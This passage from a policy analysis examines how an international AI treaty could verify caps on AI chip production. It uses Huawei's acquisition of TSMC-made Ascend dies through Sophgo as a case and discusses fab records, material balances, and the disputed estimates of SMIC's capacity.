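Counting the die area toward the manufacturer's state requires the least evidence. TSMC's wafer and test records would have included the full area regardless of the customer, so a false name on the order would not have changed the total.

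But the dies would have counted toward Taiwan's total, so China would have received at least about a year's worth of accelerator silicon without using any of its own allowance. Most of Nvidia's dies would also have counted toward Taiwan's total, because TSMC makes them mostly in Taiwan. A cap between only the United States and China would thus have missed most of both countries' AI chips.

Someone would also have had to recognise the dies as AI logic. Heim argues that the design was clearly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for a company based in China. The die's size was another warning, because 665 mm² at N7's density can hold about 60 billion transistors, twice the threshold in the 2025 foundry rule.

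#### The buyer of record

Sophgo is a Chinese company, so a rule based on the buyer would have attributed the dies to China. That attribution is correct at the country level whether or not Sophgo told the truth about Huawei. Applying the rule would have required TSMC's order book and proof of who owned Sophgo.

The rule would have worked less well with quotas for individual companies, because Sophgo's quota would have shrunk while Huawei's stayed the same. It would also have failed if Huawei had used a foreign front company, and it would have given Huawei a reason to prefer one to a Chinese front company. Warren's letter names Singapore and Malaysia as countries through which chips might pass, and CSIS warns that even a designer with US approval could be tempted to place orders for Huawei.

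However, an inspector can also ask the buyer for an explanation. Sophgo would have had to account for nearly three million very large dies. If each had become one accelerator, Sophgo would have sold more than twice the 1.3 million Ascends that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 combined. Missing products or customers would have been a strong sign of diversion, which an inspector could have found without access to Huawei.

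#### The final holder

A rule that counts dies against the holder's country comes closest to the purpose of a cap, because the dies add to the compute of whoever can build accelerators from them. Under this rule, the dies would have counted against China because Huawei held them, even if the front company had been in Singapore.

A teardown proves only that one TSMC-made die reached Huawei. To attribute all 2.9 million to the company, inspectors would have needed an inventory of its warehouses, its packaging plants and the chips it had already sold. Huawei could not have declared the dies without admitting that it had evaded US export controls. To get honest declarations, a treaty would probably have to promise that nobody would use them to impose penalties.

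States would also have to count silicon by the same rule. If Taiwan reported it by holder and China by maker, neither would count the 1.93 billion mm² of TSMC-made Ascend dies.

The rules could instead apply in sequence. A die would start on the maker's account, move to the buyer's when both sides confirmed delivery, and move to another account only when the buyer documented a sale. In this case, Sophgo would have remained responsible for every die it could not account for. Since it denied dealing with Huawei, it could hardly have asked inspectors to move the dies to Huawei's account. But if Sophgo had gone out of business, its state would have had to take over that responsibility, or the dies would have dropped out of the count.

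### Stored dies

SemiAnalysis calls the diverted dies a "die bank" that supplied Huawei through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC increased its own production. Huawei also had access to a stock of memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had bought 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, while the 2.9 million logic dies would be enough for 1.45 million. Huawei could therefore keep assembling accelerators long after TSMC stopped its deliveries.

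A treaty banning all new production of AI logic dies from 1 January 2025 would hardly have reduced Huawei's output that year, because Huawei could have used TSMC dies it already had. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024. Most were 910Bs, which have one die each, so the shipments contained 0.5 to 0.76 million dies. If only 75 percent of packages survived packaging, as CSIS reports for the 910C, Huawei used at most about a million dies in 2024. At least 1.9 million TSMC dies would then have remained, enough for about 710,000 finished 910Cs after packaging losses, which is more than the 653,000 that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in 2025.

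Huawei's stock of TSMC-made dies may have lasted into 2026. The Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 needed 2.6 to 3.0 million dies, including packaging losses. If TSMC supplied 2.9 million and SMIC made the 2.5 million that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2025, about 2.4 to 2.8 million dies were left at the end of that year. SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, and Epoch AI models Huawei's stockpile of foreign components as fully used up in 2026. These forecasts could be consistent with that many leftover dies if Huawei used the TSMC dies first, so that most of the remaining dies came from SMIC. SMIC may also have made fewer dies than forecast.

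The 430,000 Ascend 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 need about 1.1 million dies at a packaging yield of 80 percent, and all of those dies could have come from the stock made by TSMC. If negotiators based China's quota on 2026, they would get 1.43 billion mm² by counting finished accelerators, but perhaps only 0.86 billion mm² by counting newly made dies. China would presumably argue for the first method and the United States for the second.

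#### Limits on production and limits on holdings

A yearly limit on die production would have counted the Sophgo dies in 2023 and 2024, and not again when Huawei turned them into accelerators. A yearly limit on finished accelerators would have counted them when the accelerators left packaging, mostly in 2025, and would have required inspectors at Huawei's packaging partners.

A limit on holdings counts every die a state has, whether loose, packaged or installed. Under such a limit, the 1.33 to 1.93 billion mm² of dies would have counted against China's allowance from the day of delivery, so storing them would have brought no advantage.

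Holdings are much harder to verify than production. Without packaging, 2.9 million dies of standard thickness take up about 1.5 cubic metres, so an inspector would be unlikely to find them by searching and the count would have to rely on records. TSMC's records would give the number delivered, and the chips in data centres would show how many Huawei had used. The difference, less documented losses, should still be in storage. This calculation would be very imprecise with today's public estimates, because the gap between 2 million and 2.9 million dies is 600 million mm² of silicon, enough for 450,000 Ascend 910Cs.

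A limit on China's holdings would need rules for dies lost in packaging. If a quarter of the packages failed, about 725,000 of the 2.9 million dies would never have become part of a working accelerator. The limit would still count their 480 million mm² against China until Huawei proved that they were useless, and Huawei would gain by reporting more failures than it had.

A treaty could limit new dies each year and require a single declaration of existing stocks at the start. The declaration would have to cover loose dies as well as finished chips, and negotiators would need to decide whether stored dies reduce the quota for later years. If a treaty had begun in January 2025, Huawei's declaration would have included well over a million dies that, under US law, TSMC should not have made for it.

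## Linking silicon area to the monitoring of fabs

TSMC's records would have covered every wafer it made for Sophgo, whoever ended up with the dies. To enforce a cap on silicon, inspectors would need such records from every fab that can make AI logic, and would have to check them against evidence the fabs do not control. Several treaty proposals would send inspectors into fabs, but almost all count chips rather than wafers or die area.

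### What a fab records

Wafers travel through a fab in lots, usually of 25. Software follows each lot through hundreds of processing steps and records its product code, start date, completed steps and lost wafers. Fabs need this history to bill customers and trace defects.

Each product also has a mask set, the masks for all its layers. The fab logs which mask each lithography machine uses on which lot, and the machines log their working hours and the number of wafers they expose. At the end, test equipment produces a test map for each wafer, a grid that marks which dies passed.

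| Record | Wafer starts | Product mix | Good die area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot history | Direct count | Product code chosen by the fab | Only with die size and yield |
| Mask set | No | Size and layout of each die | Gross dies per wafer |
| Machine logs | Upper limit | Which masks the fab used, and how often | No |
| Test map | Finished wafers only | Number of dies per wafer | Number of passing dies, to multiply by die size |

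Inspectors could verify a cap on all wafer starts mainly from lot histories. If the cap covers only AI logic, they also need evidence of the product mix, because a product code doesn't prove what the chip is. Some of that evidence is visible on the wafer. A wafer of 140 mm² phone chips, the size of Huawei's Kirin 9030, holds about 449 complete dies, while a wafer of 400 mm² Ascend 950 dies holds about 143.

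Machine logs allow a separate estimate of output:

wafers per month = wafers exposed per hour × working hours per month ÷ exposures per wafer

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a lithography machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 580 hours a month. If each wafer passes through it 40 times, the machine can process 2,900 wafers a month, and if each needs only 30 passes, it can process almost 3,900. A fab that declared 40 passes but needed 30 could therefore hide a quarter of its output. An inspector can check the declared number by counting the masks in the product's mask set, which shows how many exposures the product requires.

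Mask sets and test maps are also among the records that a foundry and its customers least want to share, because masks contain the circuit layout and test maps reveal the yield. An inspector could calculate area from only the outer dimensions of the die and the number of passing dies in each lot. These figures would still disclose the yield, but a foundry could hardly avoid that under an area cap.

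### Wafers in, good dies out

A material balance compares what enters a plant with what leaves it and what remains inside. Nuclear inspectors use the method to check that no uranium or plutonium is missing, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers how similar accounts could work for AI chips. In a fab, the balance needs three steps:

- wafers in process at the start + wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + wafers in process at the end
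- gross dies on finished wafers = good dies + failed dies
- good dies in storage at the start + new good dies = dies sent to packaging + good dies in storage at the end

The table gives a worked example of one month at a hypothetical fab that makes both phone chips and Ascend 950 dies. The example assumes that wafers spend about four months in production and that 47 percent of the Ascend dies pass testing.

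| Step | In | Out |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 40,000 in process, 10,000 started | 8,500 finished, 500 scrapped, 41,000 in process |
| Ascend dies at test | 5,000 wafers with 715,000 gross dies | 336,000 good, 379,000 failed |
| Good Ascend dies in storage | 200,000 stored, 336,000 new | 300,000 sent to packaging, 236,000 stored |

The other 3,500 finished wafers contain phone chips. The month's good die area is 336,000 × 400 mm², or about 134 million mm². This month, 10,000 wafers would count toward a limit on wafer starts, 134 million mm² toward a limit on good die area, and at most 150,000 accelerators toward a limit on finished accelerators, since each Ascend 950 needs two dies.

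A fab is easier to audit than a nuclear fuel plant in one respect, because its wafers and dies can be counted. A fuel plant's inventory can include powder, pellets, rods and mixed scrap, which inspectors have to weigh and sample with some error. A count of wafers or dies should match the fab's records exactly. If inspectors in this example found 40,000 wafers in process instead of 41,000, the fab would have to explain where the other 1,000 went.

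A dishonest fab would therefore falsify the categories while keeping the totals consistent, for example by declaring good wafers as scrap. If the 500 scrapped wafers in the table all contained Ascend dies and the fab secretly finished them, they would yield about 33,600 good dies, enough for 16,800 accelerators a month. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats broken or surplus chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction, and the same rule would suit wafers.

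The fab could also declare good dies as failures. If the treaty required it to keep failed dies, inspectors could retest a random sample, using the same probability calculation as for random teardowns. If the fab hid 10,000 good dies among its 379,000 declared failures, retesting 87 dies would give inspectors a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If it hid 1,000, they would need to retest 872 for the same chance. They would also have to test at a low clock speed to catch slow dies recorded as dead.

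Falsified starts are harder to find from inside the balance, because a wafer that never appears in the lot history does not create a gap later. Baker suggests three checks for fabs that under-report their production:

- instruments on the machines or their power supply that monitor production
- monitoring of purchases, to find materials that the fab did not declare
- continuous monitoring of the fab's exits

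Monitoring purchases of blank wafers gives only an upper limit on wafer starts, because fabs also use blanks to test and adjust their machines. Fabs can polish some of these test wafers and use them again.

Monitoring the exits has a precedent in the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors at a former missile plant could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, departing vehicles that were large enough to carry a missile. Dies are much easier to smuggle than missiles because they are so small. A treaty could make monitoring easier by requiring fabs to ship Ascend wafers uncut, since the 5,000 wafers in the example would fill 200 boxes of 25.

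### What treaty proposals count

The draft agreement would monitor AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. A facility would have to stop making AI chips if the treaty's technical body could not track its production. The treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, could also limit the number of AI chips made each year. The limit should let states replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but prevent them from stockpiling chips that would help them build superintelligence quickly after leaving the treaty.

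This annual limit counts chips, and the draft leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex. Elsewhere the draft measures compute. For example, it requires any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. Without a similar conversion, an annual limit would count an Ascend 950 and a Rubin as one chip each, although Rubin has 17.5 times the TPP.

Other proposals also count chips, with a few exceptions:

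| Proposal | What it counts | Role of the fab |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | AI chips with unique identifiers | Instruments, purchase records, inspections, monitored exits |
| Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* | Chips, with floor area or lithography machines as a check | Inspections of the number and type of chips |
| Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | AI chips | One possible starting point for tracking |
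| *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) | Chips, with blank wafers as a controlled input | Inspections, or a verified shutdown |
| Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | AI chips and their use | Start of a chip's chain of custody |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | AI chips per year | Monitoring from fabrication onwards |

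The proposals would use information about production for different purposes, neither of which requires a measure of silicon. Baker and colleagues focus on verifying what thousands of AI chips do over several months, so the fab matters to them mainly because it is where chips first appear. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to train a model across many small sites, which would be harder to find than one large site.

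Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the maximum number of chips it could make. Either measure first gives a maximum number of wafers, and inspectors would then need a die size and a yield to convert wafers into chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* mentions blank wafers among the materials that states could restrict and suggests checking that fabs make no more than a maximum number of chips, but it does not connect the two ideas.

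*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. In its tables, six track chip production, three include fab inspections, and two cap production, but none has both a cap and fab inspections. That is probably too strict a reading of the draft agreement, one of the two with a cap, because it does monitor the facilities that produce AI chips. However, it leaves the methods to an annex, so nobody has yet specified which fab records would support the cap.

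Koopmanschap and Barten consider control of new chips one of the easier parts of an agreement, because so few companies make advanced logic, HBM and lithography machines. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect existing chips to be harder to find, particularly in small facilities.

Baker's cost estimate supports the same conclusion. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern fabs, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors about 700 nuclear facilities and carried out around 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. However, Baker assumes that inspectors can verify production without interrupting it. If they had to stop the machines to count wafers, the cost could be much higher.

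Because TSMC makes most AI chips, Taiwan would have to take part. The draft agreement points out that Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but still lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities, through an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could open TSMC's fabs to inspectors without settling Taiwan's legal status.

### Precedents for wafer units

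The Commerce Department already measures fab capacity in wafer starts per year to enforce a condition of the CHIPS Act of 2022. Companies that accept subsidies under the act agree not to significantly expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, and the department's rule treats capacity growth of more than 5 percent as significant. The rule was meant to limit investment in factories, so regulators did not need to know which chips a fab makes or how many of them work.

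The rule is more lenient towards older processes, which for logic means 28nm and above. The OECD's classification for semiconductor statistics similarly combines wafer capacity with the process node and the type of chip. Epoch AI uses wafers as an intermediate step and converts them into accelerators using assumed die sizes and yields. All three therefore need information besides the number of wafers.

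Arms control has also used physical size as a unit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, which was easier to define than their fighting power. Britain responded with the Nelson class of battleships, which carried all their main guns in front of the bridge to save weight on armour. A cap on die area would give chip designers a similar incentive to get more performance from each square millimetre.

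### Estimates of SMIC's capacity

Without access to fab records, analysts disagree widely about how many advanced wafers China makes.

| Source | Wafers per month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, April 2025 | nearly 50,000 | SMIC's advanced capacity in 2025 |
| CSIS, via Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* | 50,000 | SMIC's target for 7nm at the end of 2025 |
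| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at the end of 2025 |
| UBS, via Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* | 30,000–50,000 | China's capacity at 28/22nm and below |
| Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* | under 20,000 | China's output of "relatively advanced" chips |

Nikkei Asia got its figure from two unnamed people. According to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), the report appeared on 25 February 2026, weeks after the date for which SemiAnalysis had forecast 45,000 wafers a month for SMIC alone.

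Nikkei Asia does not specify whether its figure of 20,000 wafers is monthly or annual. Tom's Hardware interprets it as monthly, and a rough calculation supports this. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which contain 2.14 million dies. With 143 dies per wafer, a die yield of 47 percent and a packaging yield of 80 percent, they need about 40,000 wafers. An annual output of 20,000 wafers would cover only about half of that, even if none were used for phone chips.

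Differences in scope do not explain the gap. Nikkei Asia covers all of China and SemiAnalysis only SMIC, so Nikkei Asia's figure should be larger. Nikkei Asia's article does not define "relatively advanced" chips, but it describes nodes of 10nm and below as advanced, a category at least as broad as SemiAnalysis's 7nm and below.

The more important difference is probably between capacity and output. SemiAnalysis estimates what SMIC's lines could process, and Nikkei Asia reports what Chinese fabs produce. If both figures are right, SMIC used less than 45 percent of its advanced capacity. A lack of orders is unlikely to be the reason, because Nikkei Asia's sources describe a shortage of advanced production capacity. Technical problems are a better explanation. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that yield and throughput were "still issues" at SMIC, and machines that need frequent adjustment process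 fewer wafers than their specifications suggest.

SemiAnalysis may also have overestimated the capacity, although it called its figure conservative. UBS puts all Chinese capacity at 28/22nm and below at no more than 50,000 wafers a month, and Tom's Hardware infers that the 7nm lines make considerably fewer. The 50,000 that industry sources gave CSIS was a target, so it is weak evidence of what SMIC achieved. CSIS's own figure for SMIC's 7nm output was 20,000 wafers a month, close to Nikkei Asia's.

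The gap between 20,000 and 45,000 wafers a month amounts to 300,000 wafers a year. At a yield of 47 percent, those wafers would provide about 8 billion mm² of good Ascend 950 dies, more than five times the die area in Huawei's accelerators in 2026. After packaging losses, that would be enough for 8 million accelerators, if Huawei had the memory for them. Estimates this far apart cannot show whether China is complying with a cap near its current production, but counting lots inside SMIC's fabs would settle the difference within days.

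### Fabs outside SMIC

A balance for SMIC alone would also miss part of Chinese production. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* relays a Reuters report that Hua Hong can now make 7nm-class chips and expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei was reportedly involved, and the Chinese accelerator designer Biren plans to use the line. This is consistent with Ahmad and Wagner's report that SMIC is licensing its processes to Hua Hong.

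If several thousand means 4,000 wafers a month, all with dies the size of the Ascend 950's, a year's production at a 47 percent yield would be enough for about 1.3 million accelerators after packaging losses. At a 20 percent yield, which may be more realistic for a new line, it would be enough for about 550,000. Either figure is large compared with Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, so an agreement that monitored only SMIC would have a serious gap.

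More fabs may follow. Nikkei Asia reports that one Huawei-linked company in southern China runs test production for Huawei's chips and another aims to make chips more advanced than 10nm. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* relays a Financial Times report that three plants meant to serve Huawei could together exceed SMIC's capacity at the time on similar lines. The plants' ownership is unclear, and Huawei said it had no plans to build its own.

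Inspectors could not rely on companies' descriptions of these sites. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC does not explicitly call any of its facilities "advanced". Industry sources told CSIS that two other Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American equipment by promising to use it only for chips less advanced than 14nm. The sources also said that SMIC needed the same types of equipment for its 7nm lines. A treaty would therefore have to define the fabs it covers by their equipment, and inspectors would have to visit fabs whose owners say they make only older chips.

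Inspections of declared fabs could miss secret ones, and nuclear inspections have had the same weakness. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared nuclear facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. The known failures involved undeclared facilities, which the IAEA usually learned of from national intelligence agencies. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret fabs are not yet a pressing problem because advanced chip production is too large and complex to hide. But a state would not need a secret fab if it could secretly upgrade the process inside a known one.

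### How much an inspector learns from wafers

Even an exact wafer count does not show which chips a fab is making. SemiAnalysis explains that SMIC used a fairly small share of its advanced capacity for Ascend dies in 2025 because small phone chips were more profitable at low yields. That share could change quickly. If SMIC switched 1,000 wafers a month from phone chips to Ascend 950 dies, its total wafer starts would stay the same, but Huawei would gain about 320,000 accelerators a year. Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could give up some of its own phone chips, since other Chinese phone makers can buy from TSMC. The US export rule of November 2026 may now make such a switch harder if Chinese designers who lose access to TSMC compete for SMIC's wafers.

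Negotiators could cap all advanced wafers to avoid having to tell products apart, but this would also restrict phones and laptops. According to the draft agreement, AI chips are easy to recognise by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. However, HBM is added only during packaging, so it can't identify a die in the fab, and Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably has none. Inspectors in a fab would have to check the die's layout as well as its size, because a designer can divide an accelerator into phone-sized chiplets.

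Wafers also differ greatly in how much compute they provide. At a yield of 47 percent, a wafer of Ascend 950 dies is enough for about 34 accelerators with a combined TPP of 270,000, before packaging losses. A wafer with 60 Rubin dies at yields of 50 to 85 percent gives 15 to 25 accelerators and a TPP of 2.1 to 3.6 million, or 8 to 13 times as much. The lot history would list one wafer in each case. An inspector would need the node, the design and the yield to estimate compute, and a foundry's customers and engineers want to protect the last two.

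SMIC would have a further reason to resist. The machine logs that reveal its output would also reveal which foreign machines it uses, how it got around export controls and where its process has trouble. If the US government received this information, it could use it to tighten those controls.

These objections are strongest against using wafers to limit compute. An inspector looking for undeclared production does not need to know the TPP of every product. A fab that secretly makes accelerators has to use wafers, machine time and masks, so to hide this production it must falsify several records consistently, including some that suppliers also hold. The Chinese government would also have some of this information, since Nikkei Asia reports that central and local authorities help decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer gets.

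Inspectors can also count wafers months before the chips are finished. If they saw starts of Ascend wafers double in January, the other party could object in February. SMIC takes about eight months to make a chip, so the first of the extra accelerators would not be ready until about September.
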